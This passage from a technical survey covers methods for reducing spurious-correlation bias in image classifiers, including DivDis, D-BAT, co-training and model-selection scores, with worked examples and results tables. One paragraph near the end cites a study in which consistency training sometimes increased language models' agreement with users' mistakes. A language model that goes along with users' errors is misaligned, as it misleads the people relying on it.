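On CelebA, the classifier fell from 72.8% to below 10% when trained on completely correlated data, and the penalty hardly helped. A practitioner with no bias-free samples should therefore measure the zero-shot classifier before training, since it may be better than the trained one. On Waterbirds, the penalty gained 15 points over plain training and 11 over the random words, but the resulting 57.9% is still far below what other methods reach when 5% of the samples are bias-free.

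The zero-shot result on Waterbirds also shows that CLIP can have its own bias. *PRISM* (2025) also reports a gap for zero-shot CLIP, with 38.3% for the worst group and 92.8% on average. CLIP was not trained on the Waterbirds labels, so the gap must come from its pretraining or from the class names. Both are plausible, since web photographs usually show waterbirds near water and the word "waterbird" contains "water". Păduraru and colleagues argue that the biases they find come mostly from the fine-tuning dataset. Their CelebA results are consistent with this, but their Waterbirds results suggest that pretraining contributes too.

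Choosing a larger model does not reliably reduce bias. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 image-text models zero-shot. One benchmark was UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead a classifier about the type of car. In comparisons where only model size changed, larger models gained 2.6 points on ImageNet but lost 4.2 points of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, though results varied widely between pairs. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

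The pretraining data were a better guide. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on a similar-sized unfiltered collection averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, although differences in architecture may also have contributed. On CelebA, models trained on another filtered collection averaged 86.2% zero-shot, about the same as uLA after training on CelebA itself. A well-chosen image-text model is therefore a serious option when bias-free samples are absent, provided that ordinary words describe the classes and the model's own bias is small on the task.

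## Using unlabelled data from elsewhere and a handful of new labels

A practitioner whose training set has no bias-free images may still be able to collect some without knowing which they are. Suppose every labelled image shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. Unlabelled images from other places are easy to collect, and a few may show cows on sand or camels on grass. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background agree on every labelled image but disagree on these few. Diversification methods therefore train several classifiers to agree on the labelled images and differ on the unlabelled ones. A person then labels a few of the images on which the classifiers disagree to determine which classifier to keep.

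### How DivDis trains classifiers that differ

DivDis, which Lee and colleagues introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, does this with a single network. The network ends in several *heads*, small final layers that each make their own prediction from the same shared features. Most of the experiments use two heads, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i).$$

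The cross-entropy term makes every head fit the labelled images. The other two terms use only the unlabelled images, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their strength. The mutual-information penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MI}}(f_i,f_j) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i,\hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big).$$

Here $p(\hat{y}_i,\hat{y}_j)$ is how often each pair of predictions occurs across the unlabelled images, and $p(\hat{y}_i)\otimes p(\hat{y}_j)$ is how often it would occur if the heads' predictions were independent. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero only when the two distributions match.

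The table uses four unlabelled images to show which heads this penalty favours. It compares possible heads with one that classifies by background, assuming that every head assigns probability 1 to its predictions.

| Unlabelled image | Background head | Animal head | Reversed background head | Constant head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow | camel | cow |
| Cow on sand | camel | cow | cow | cow |
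| Camel on grass | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel | cow | cow |
| Mutual information with the background head | 0.69 (for a copy) | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

The background and animal heads produce all four pairs of answers equally often, so their penalty is zero. An exact copy of the background head gets the largest possible penalty, $\log 2 = 0.69$. So does the reversed head, because its answer is completely predictable from the background head's. DivDis trains the heads to be independent rather than opposed because a reversed head disagrees on every image but still relies on the background.

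The constant head also avoids the penalty, since its answer reveals nothing about any other head's. A network could learn to answer "cow" for every unfamiliar-looking photograph while still fitting the labelled ones. To prevent this, DivDis adds a penalty on each head's overall mix of answers,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big),$$

where $p(y)$ is the expected share of each class, usually taken from the labelled data. If half the animals should be cows, the constant head now costs 0.69 and the other heads cost nothing. In a test on completely correlated Waterbirds data, removing this term lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5%.

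### Picking the images to label

DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how far apart the heads' predictions are,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x)-f_j(x)|,$$

and asks a person to label the highest-ranked ones. It keeps the head that gets most of them right. With made-up probabilities for the same four images, the ranking works as follows.

| Unlabelled image | Probability of "cow", animal head | Probability of "cow", background head | Difference |
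|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Camel on grass | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The person labels the cow on sand first because the label "cow" supports the animal head, while a label for the cow on grass would not help choose between the heads.

With two classes and two heads, exactly one head is correct on each image where they disagree. If the better head is correct on 80% of these images, choosing the head that matches a single label selects the better one 80% of the time, and choosing the head that matches most of five labels selects it 94% of the time. Lee and colleagues use 16 labels in most experiments. If each head gets about eight of those right, there is reason to suspect that neither has learned the core feature.

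Labelling random images is less efficient because the heads agree on many of them. For $N$ heads, if the best has an error rate lower than the next by $\Delta$, the paper proves that

$$m = \frac{2\,(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels are enough to pick the best one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For two heads 30 points apart and 95% certainty, this gives about 100 labels. On the images that join a digit to a photograph, 32 random labels were enough in practice, and a single label sufficed when DivDis chose the image. A person could also choose without any new labels there, by looking at heat maps of the regions each head used in a training image. One head used the digit and the other the photograph.

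### Results at complete correlation

To test DivDis, Lee and colleagues deleted all the bias-free samples from several training sets and used the original validation sets as unlabelled data. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The CelebA rows use attribute pairs other than the usual hair colour and gender.

| Dataset | Class | Bias attribute | Plain training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
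| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA | mouth slightly open | lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | attractive | smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA | wavy hair | high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | heavy makeup | big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI (text) | relation between two sentences | negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

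DivDis scores highest in every case except wavy hair, where it does worse than plain training. Plain training scored 71.9% on wavy hair, so cheekbones were probably not much easier to learn than hair, which left less for diversification to correct.

The gain on Waterbirds comes from training the heads to differ, not just from having labels to choose between them. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, because both networks had learned nearly the same thing.

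With four labels, DivDis also outperformed two alternatives that each used 128. One added labelled bias-free images to the training set, and the other retrained the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group. But neither alternative used the unlabelled images, so DivDis's result reflects information from those images as well as from its four labels.

On the joined digits and photographs, where standard methods did no better than 50%, DivDis scored over 75%. A harder version combined four small images, each of which predicted the class by itself. With four heads, the best accuracy for each feature was 99.4% for handwritten digits, 75.1% for house numbers, 66.1% for clothing and 53.4% for photographs of objects. Guessing would score 50%, and a network trained specifically on the object photographs reached 68.7%. If the core feature is the hardest of several, DivDis may never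 produce a head that uses it, and more labels for choosing among the heads would not help.

The method also did poorly on the standard version of CelebA, where some blond men remain in the training set. It scored 55.0% on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice tuned with bias labels. This may be because hair colour and gender are also related in the unlabelled images. If so, a head that classified hair correctly would not be independent of one that classified gender, and the penalty would discourage learning that pair of heads.

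Two medical experiments come closer to practical use. For tumour detection in a hospital absent from the training set, DivDis used unlabelled images from that hospital and reached 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best other method that used unlabelled data. In chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers had chosen the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing the bias attribute.

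### Asking for opposite answers

D-BAT, which Pagliardini and colleagues introduced in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), asks for opposition instead of independence. As Benoit and colleagues describe it, D-BAT trains one network in the ordinary way and then trains a separate network to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities for "cow", the penalty on an unlabelled image is

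$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big).$$

Suppose the first network classifies by background and gives a cow on sand a 5% probability of being a cow. The penalty is 2.35 if the second network also assigns 5%, but only 0.10 if it assigns 95%.

This works well if all the unlabelled images show cows on sand or camels on grass, because the second network then identifies the animal correctly whenever it disagrees with the background rule. If the set also includes a cow on grass, D-BAT pushes the second network to label it a camel, which contradicts the training labels.

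### How the unlabelled images affect the result

DivDis and D-BAT therefore need different unlabelled data. Suppose the classes are equally common and the background rule is right on a share $s$ of the unlabelled images. The mutual information between a perfect animal head and a perfect background head is then

$$\log 2 + s\log s + (1-s)\log(1-s).$$

This is zero when $s$ is 50%, but 0.13 at 75%, 0.37 at 90% and 0.69 at 100%. It is also 0.69 at 0%, where D-BAT works best. When $s$ is not 50%, DivDis therefore penalises the pair of classifiers it is supposed to find.

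Benoit and colleagues found losses of up to 30 points on images that join a digit to a photograph, and these losses follow this pattern. Changing the strength of the penalty did not fix the mismatch. The effect was milder on CelebA when hair colour and gender were completely correlated in training. The figures below are average accuracies, and the DivDis row uses a variant that trains the classifiers one after the other.

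| Method | Bias rule right on 0% of unlabelled images | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis, sequential version | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Moving from one method's best proportion to the other's lowered performance here by less than two points. Using unlabelled images with the same complete correlation as the training set lowered it by at least ten. In practice, finding unlabelled images that break the correlation at all may matter more than getting the proportion exactly right.

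A practitioner can't estimate the proportion of images that contradict the bias from how often the DivDis heads disagree. With two equally common classes, two independent heads disagree on half the images by construction, even if only 5% of the images contradict the bias.

### How the network affects the result

Disagreement alone doesn't lead a classifier to the core feature. In the four-image example, the correct labels are cow, cow, camel, camel. Seven other labellings agree with the correct one, and with each other, on at most two of the four images. A flexible network could produce any of them and still fit the training set. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that, for a two-class set of $n$ unlabelled images, there can be $2n-1$ classifiers that agree with the correct labels, and with each other, on at most half of the images.

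In practice, a network's architecture and pretraining make it more likely to learn some labellings than others. The paper measured how much this matters on completely correlated Waterbirds data, and the table gives worst-group accuracy for a selection of networks. The DivDis figures always use the better head, which assumes that the new labels pick it correctly.

| Starting network | Plain training | D-BAT | DivDis |
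|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer, self-supervised (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| Vision transformer, self-supervised (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |

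All the pretraining used ImageNet. With the kind of network that Lee and colleagues used, DivDis scored 70.5%, compared with the 82.4% they reported, perhaps because Benoit and colleagues turned off data augmentation and used a different build of Waterbirds. With a vision transformer pretrained with labels, DivDis did worse than plain training. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy of those tested but wasn't the best choice for DivDis, so ImageNet accuracy wasn't a reliable way to choose a network. Training more classifier heads didn't help either. With the MoCo-v2 network, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five.

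The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept one training set fixed and built two unlabelled sets for D-BAT, each designed to contradict the feature that one of two architectures preferred. A simple feedforward network scored 89.2% with one set and 55.4% with the other, while a ResNet-18 scored 56.7% and 77.0%. They built these sets to expose the effect, so differences this large may be rare, but a network that worked well on one dataset may still do poorly on another.

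This objection is serious in practice because a practitioner needs labelled bias-free images to find out which network works, and the few labels used to choose between two heads may not be enough to choose among ten networks as well. Benoit and colleagues suggest either estimating the proportion of bias-free images and mixing the two penalties accordingly, or giving each classifier a different architecture.

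### Building the difference into the models

In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) had earlier used different architectures, training one model to use mainly shape and another to use mainly texture. The shape model receives only the edges in an image, while the texture model, a BagNet, processes the image in small patches and cannot use its overall layout.

The two models then learn from each other's predictions through *co-training*. Each model labels the unlabelled images, and the most confident labels from both go into a shared training set. Both models train on that set, and the process repeats with more of the unlabelled images each time. Finally, an ordinary network trains on the combined labels. The method needs no new human labels, but someone has to choose two models, at least one of which is poor at detecting the bias.

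Jain and colleagues tested this on CelebA with gender as the class and hair colour as the bias attribute. The labelled set contained only blond women and non-blond men, while gender and hair colour were independent in the unlabelled set.

| Training | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, labelled images only | 67.1% |
| Ordinary network, trained on its own labels | 71.9% |
| Shape model's labels alone | 86.6% |
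| Co-training of shape and texture models | 92.0% |

Co-training helped most where the bias had done the most harm. Accuracy on women without blond hair rose from 47.1% for the ordinary network trained on its own labels to 86.7% after co-training.

On photographs tinted a different colour for each class, co-training brought almost no further benefit. The final network scored 57.9% with labels from both models and 57.8% with labels from the shape model alone. Nearly all the improvement came from removing colour, so the result depends on knowing that the bias is in the colour. On CelebA, by contrast, the texture model added information that the edges lacked.

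### When the unlabelled data share the bias

If the unlabelled images also show only cows on grass and camels on sand, a classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background will agree on all of them. Labelling these images wouldn't help tell the two apart, and training classifiers to disagree on them would only push one away from the training labels. Methods that don't train for disagreement can still change the classifier, but these images give them little information for correcting its bias.

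Jain and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with a completely biased unlabelled set of 2,000 blond women and 2,000 non-blond men. Co-training raised the texture model from 69.4% to 76.5%, because the shape model's mistakes did not depend on hair colour. But the final network reached only 78.5%, less than the 80.9% the shape model had scored before training on any unlabelled images. A practitioner who knew that colour was the problem would have done better to keep the shape model in this case.

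More bias-free images do not always help when a biased model supplies the labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a weaker pretrained model, the teacher, that learns from labelled data and then labels a larger set for a stronger model, the student. Let $\eta_\ell$, $\eta_u$ and $\eta_t$ be the bias-free ratios of the labelled, unlabelled and test data. In their regression model, if the teacher and student represent the bias attribute in unrelated ways and unlabelled data are plentiful, the correlation adds an error of

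$$C\,(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 \;\text{ for the teacher}, \qquad C\,(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 \;\text{ for the student},$$

with the same constant $C$. If 5% of the labelled data and half of the test data are bias-free, the teacher's error is $0.2025\,C$. The student's is zero if 5% of the unlabelled data are bias-free too, but rises to $0.2025\,C$ if the unlabelled data are balanced. Balancing removes the student's advantage on this part of the error. Intuitively, a biased teacher is least reliable on bias-free images, so a set with more of them contains more wrong labels.

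Experiments on Waterbirds, BFFHQ and two other image datasets followed the same pattern. With a biased teacher, the student's gain was positive when the labelled and unlabelled sets had the same bias-free ratio, and it shrank as the unlabelled set became more balanced. With a teacher trained on balanced data, adding bias-free unlabelled images helped. Gain is measured relative to the teacher, so a student can show a gain and still rely heavily on the background. The theory assumes that the teacher would learn the correct rule from unlimited labelled data at any bias-free ratio, so it does not cover complete correlation, where the labelled data fit both the correct rule and the biased one.

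Liu and colleagues partly correct the mismatch by retraining the student on the images it classifies most confidently, using generalised cross-entropy to limit the influence of wrong labels. Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons across the datasets. When the teacher is biased and the unlabelled data are balanced, selecting confident images removes many of the bias-free ones, which brings the unlabelled set closer to the teacher's ratio.

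The texture model of Jain and colleagues shows the same effect. Training it on its own labels for balanced unlabelled images lowered its accuracy from 69.4% to 64.9%. With completely biased unlabelled images, its accuracy stayed at 69.2%. Balanced unlabelled data help a method that relies on disagreement, but can harm one that trains on a biased model's predictions.

Training a model to give consistent answers does not solve this problem either. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven methods that train language models to give similar answers across samples or phrasings. One task was to score restaurant reviews. In training, reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have sentiment scores of 3 or 4, and the test reversed this relation. The methods had little systematic effect on the models' reliance on the word, although they more often increased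 another fault, agreeing with users' mistakes.

Some of these methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score, such as the probability the model assigns to it. Africa and Mani prove that this selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to have it. If a classifier always follows the bias, its answers are perfectly consistent, but choosing among them changes nothing because they all rely on "ambiance".

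### What this route costs

A DivDis training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, because the network processes an unlabelled batch as well as a labelled one. Additional heads add little. D-BAT needs a separate network for each classifier. A person can label sixteen examples in minutes when the question is whether an animal is a cow, but labelling tumours may require a specialist. In either case, the labeller must go by the core feature, even when the background suggests a different label.

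The unlabelled images are harder to replace because they have to come from somewhere the correlation fails, such as another hospital or a different season. In the strict setting, where only the biased training set exists, DivDis lacks the images it needs. Reusing the training images as unlabelled data doesn't help, because every head that fits their labels makes the same predictions on them.

DivDis's 82.4% on Waterbirds is not comparable with results from CDvG or BiasEdit at a bias-free ratio of 0%, because DivDis used the validation images without their labels. These probably included more bias-free images than Lee and colleagues had removed from the training set.

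## Choosing and testing a model when no one has labelled the bias

DivDis uses a few new labels to choose between two heads. Every other method also requires choices, such as the learning rate, the weight on flagged images and when to stop training. Practitioners usually make these choices by comparing accuracy on a validation set split at random from the training data. That set contains the same correlation, so a heavily biased network often scores highest.

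If a network classifies a share $A$ of bias-aligned images and a share $C$ of bias-free images correctly, its validation accuracy at a bias-free ratio of $r$ is

$$(1-r)A + rC.$$

When 5% of images are bias-free, a classifier that only follows the bias has an overall accuracy of 95%, while one that is right on 90% of every group has 90%. When 0.5% are bias-free, improving accuracy on them by 50 points raises overall accuracy by only a quarter of a point, and losing about a quarter of a point on bias-aligned images cancels that gain.

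Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose images have different colour casts. The hospital matched the diagnosis in 98% of the training and validation images. The network with the best validation accuracy scored 99.0% on the validation images but only 55.3% on a test set with equally sized groups.

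### What bias labels add to the choice of settings

Someone who labels the bias attribute in the validation images can choose settings by worst-group accuracy instead, and many published results depend on this. Lee and colleagues compare the two rules in the DivDis paper, taking the figures for the other methods from Liu and colleagues. All results below are worst-group accuracies on test images. The CVaR DRO method concentrates on the samples with the highest loss.

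| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

When worst-group accuracy isn't used to choose the model, it falls by 34 points on Waterbirds and 53 on CelebA for LfF, and by 24 and about 41 for Just Train Twice. Both methods then do worse than plain training, for which Liu and colleagues reported 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

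Using bias labels to choose settings can help plain training too. Tsirigotis and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA for plain training tuned this way. The Waterbirds figure equals the best result for Just Train Twice. The figures come from different papers, so other differences in set-up may matter, but some of the gains that papers credit to debiasing methods probably come from the validation labels.

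DivDis depends much less on the selection rule. When Lee and colleagues varied the strength of its two penalties on Waterbirds, average accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution rose and fell with worst-group accuracy on the target images. A practitioner could therefore set these penalties without bias labels, though choosing a head still requires some new class labels. On CelebA, DivDis did equally poorly whichever rule was used.

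### When high accuracy on bias-free images means a reversed bias

A selection rule can also err in the opposite direction. According to Seo and colleagues, several earlier papers chose the final network by its accuracy on bias-free test images alone. For the networks Seo and colleagues trained with no bias-free images, the table compares this rule with selection on a random validation set, which they used for the results already given. Both are rules for choosing among states of a network saved during training. Each cell gives accuracy on bias-free images first, then on bias-aligned ones.

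| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by validation | Waterbirds, chosen by bias-free test | Dogs and Cats, chosen by validation | Dogs and Cats, chosen by bias-free test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 21.7 / 95.1 | 34.2 / 93.7 | 20.0 / 97.3 | 25.8 / 93.5 |
| LfF | 39.9 / 83.5 | 71.6 / 63.6 | 30.4 / 83.5 | 54.4 / 59.8 |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 63.1 / 48.4 | 75.0 / 38.2 | 40.1 / 71.6 | 74.9 / 39.0 |
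| SelecMix | 54.7 / 84.2 | 83.7 / 27.9 | 32.4 / 72.3 | 81.0 / 29.0 |
| BiasEdit | 58.3 / 91.5 | 69.0 / 83.1 | 59.0 / 96.9 | 69.0 / 94.4 |

Under the second rule, SelecMix has the highest bias-free accuracy on both datasets, but its Waterbirds network is the one that mostly uses the background in reverse, predicting waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. It misclassifies 72% of the pictures in which bird and background match, compared with about half for guessing, so in use it would get most ordinary pictures wrong.

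SelecMix probably passes through this state during training, because mixing weakens the original association and sometimes reverses it. Choosing by bias-free accuracy then selects the point in training when the reversal is strongest. This rule also inflates the results of BiasEdit, which does work, by about ten points on bias-free images. Nobody could get that gain in practice without labelled test images.

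Both accuracies are therefore necessary. In their study of how debiasing papers evaluate methods, Lee and colleagues, a different team from the one behind DivDis, propose combining them in an *Align-Conflict score*, the harmonic mean

$$\frac{2AC}{A+C}.$$

On Waterbirds, SelecMix scores 66 under the first rule and 42 under the second, while BiasEdit scores 71 under the first. With two classes, a classifier that follows the bias perfectly scores 0 and one that guesses scores 50, though both have a group-balanced accuracy of 50%. The score works on a random validation set, so no one has to move scarce bias-free images out of the training data to balance the validation set. The validation set must still contain some bias-free images, and someone has to identify them.

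### Scores that need no bias labels

Tsirigotis and colleagues replace the missing bias labels with the predictions of the biased model in their method, uLA. Let $S_{y,b}$ be the validation images of class $y$ that the biased model assigns to class $b$. For $K$ classes, the score of a classifier $f$ is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,b}\mathrm{Acc}(f; S_{y,b}),$$

its accuracy in each cell, averaged with equal weight. With few classes they use the lowest cell instead of the average. They compute the score after every pass through the data to decide when to stop, and use it to choose the learning rate, the strength of the adjustment and several other settings.

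Suppose a validation set has 1,000 images from two equally common classes, and 50 of the images are bias-free. The biased model and the classifier under test are separate networks.

| Score | Classifier that follows the bias | Classifier that is 90% right on every group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced score, when the biased model follows the bias | 50% | 90% |
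| Balanced score, when the biased model is always right | 95% | 90% |

In the second row, the 50 bias-free images fill two of the four cells and count as much as the other 950. In the third row, the biased model has also learned to classify the bias-free images correctly, so those two cells are empty. The score is then ordinary accuracy averaged over the classes, and the biased classifier again scores higher.

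Tsirigotis and colleagues limit this risk by fitting only a linear classifier to self-supervised features, because a linear classifier is too simple to memorise the whole training set. They trained networks with many random settings on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at a bias-free ratio of 1%. The correlation between the score and group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.89) with this biased model and 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) with one trained end to end on the class labels. The intervals overlap, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Even a correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation in test accuracy unexplained.

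The score also needs bias-free images in the validation set. If 2,000 images from the running example are held back at a bias-free ratio of 0.5%, only about ten are bias-free, so they fill at most ten of the 90 cells meant for them. A cell with a single image has an accuracy of 0% or 100%. When the bias and the label are completely correlated, the only images outside the diagonal cells are bias-aligned ones that the biased model got wrong, the same false alarms that mislead reweighting methods.

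Two other methods in the comparison by Tsirigotis and colleagues use no bias labels. Bardenhagen and colleagues stop training a network early and use its mistakes to form validation groups. Their method reached worst-group accuracies of 78.5% on Waterbirds and 78.9% on CelebA. MaskTune hides parts of the images in a second round of training to make the network use other parts, and avoids the validation problem by not tuning its settings. It reached 86.4% on Waterbirds and 78.0% on CelebA, compared with 86.1% and 86.5% for uLA.

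When no bias-free images exist, Seo and colleagues suggest building a validation set from edited images, though they did not test this separately. If the editor changes the wrong feature, the training and validation images share the mistake, so the validation score can be misleadingly high. A network that recognises traces of editing could also score well on edited validation images while still relying on the bias in real ones. Using a different editor for validation would reduce the second problem but not the first.

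A person can check the model by acting as the teacher in counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), judging images edited to change the classifier's prediction. *Feedback accuracy* is the share of these edits for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If 200 edits change the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling", but 170 of them only darken a watermark and the teacher agrees with the other 30, feedback accuracy is 15%. Computing it requires no bias labels or bias-free images, but the person must be able to interpret the edits.

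### Five correction methods with very little data

Delzer and Bender tested what happens when both the training and the validation data are small and biased. They used five datasets, four of them in two versions. Each version had 800 training images, with eight in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with two in each rare group. In the symmetric versions, 2% of the images in each class were bias-free. In the asymmetric versions, the bias attribute was evenly split in one class, while 98% of the images in the other class had the same value. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural correlation between maturity and size.

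Delzer and Bender started all five methods from the same biased ResNet-18. Besides group DRO and CFKD, they tested deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. They also tested P-ClArC, which finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the bias attribute and removes it, and RR-ClArC, which penalises the network for responding to that direction.

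The four methods other than CFKD need group labels. Delzer and Bender ran each of them once with true labels and once with groups they discovered using SpRAy, a tool that clusters heat maps of what a network relies on. The table gives group-balanced test accuracy for the datasets where discovery worked well enough to continue. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for true groups and the second for discovered ones.

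| Dataset | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tumours, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
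| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Across all nine versions with true groups, the average gain was about 4 points for DFR, 7 for group DRO, 11 for P-ClArC, 14 for RR-ClArC and 19 for CFKD. DFR did poorly partly because its balanced set usually had only 32 images, most of which the network had already memorised. DFR gained 10 points on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group.

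CFKD's lead calls for some caution. Its teacher was again artificial and trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. Bender also led the development of CFKD. The method gained nothing on the asymmetric tumour images, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because only a specialist can judge whether an edited tissue image is realistic.

Delzer and Bender found it hard to discover the groups even though they knew which bias they had planted. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they outlined the clusters by hand. In the Squares dataset, where the bias attribute is the brightness of the background, the discovered groups were nearly perfect. On the symmetric Smiling data, where it is the opacity of a watermark, only 20% of the images in one discovered rare group belonged there. With hair colour as the class and gender as the bias, the clusters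 often reflected background colour instead, and they gave up on discovered groups for both versions.

Choosing among the corrected networks was just as difficult. On the symmetric Squares data, RR-ClArC's test accuracy differed by seven points between true and discovered labels, even though the labels were almost identical. On the Smiling data, the discovered labels were good enough for training but not for choosing a network. One of the 20 networks with the highest validation scores would have done about as well on the test set as the best network with true labels, but its validation score didn't stand out, and the chosen network scored 57.0%.

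The symmetric validation sets contain four bias-free images, so a network that guesses on such images gets all four right one time in 16. If 50 settings all produce networks that guess independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 96%. Even a network that is right on 90% of bias-free images gets all four right only 66% of the time. Trying more settings therefore makes it more likely that the chosen network was just lucky, which may be why group DRO, with very few settings to tune, gave relatively steady results.

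### How many bias-free test images are enough

The final test needs far more images than that. If a network classifies a share $p$ of $n$ bias-free images correctly, the approximate 95% interval for its true accuracy is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 60% on 50 images has a margin of error of 14 points either way, or 46% to 74%. With two classes, this result doesn't rule out guessing. At the same accuracy, the margin falls to 7 points with 200 images and to 5 points with about 370. If only 0.5% of images are bias-free, a random sample would need about 74,000 images to include 370 bias-free ones, so a practitioner usually has to look for them deliberately.

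Comparing two networks on the same images is more efficient, because the comparison depends only on the images that exactly one of them gets right. But 50 images can still be too few. Suppose only the first network is right on ten of them and only the second is right on five. If the networks were equally accurate, those 15 images would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time.

Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy figures. If a network's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups and the test set has 50 images per group, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74%. With 100 groups, as in Colored MNIST, it would average about 66%. In the study by Delzer and Bender, four of the five methods had the same worst-group accuracy on the follicles, 66.7%, which suggests that the group contained very few test images.

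These intervals account only for variation in the choice of test images. Retraining the same method from another random starting point also changes the result. For example, uLA's worst-group accuracy on CelebA had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over five runs.

### Whether the benchmarks resemble real data

A method can pass a careful test on Waterbirds or Colored MNIST and still do harm on data with a different kind of bias. In most benchmarks, every value of the bias attribute points strongly to one class. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measure how unusual this is. They define the *magnitude* of a bias for one value $b$ of the attribute as the divergence

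$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid b)\big),$$

which is zero if knowing $b$ reveals nothing about the class. The *prevalence* of bias is the share of samples whose value has a magnitude above some threshold.

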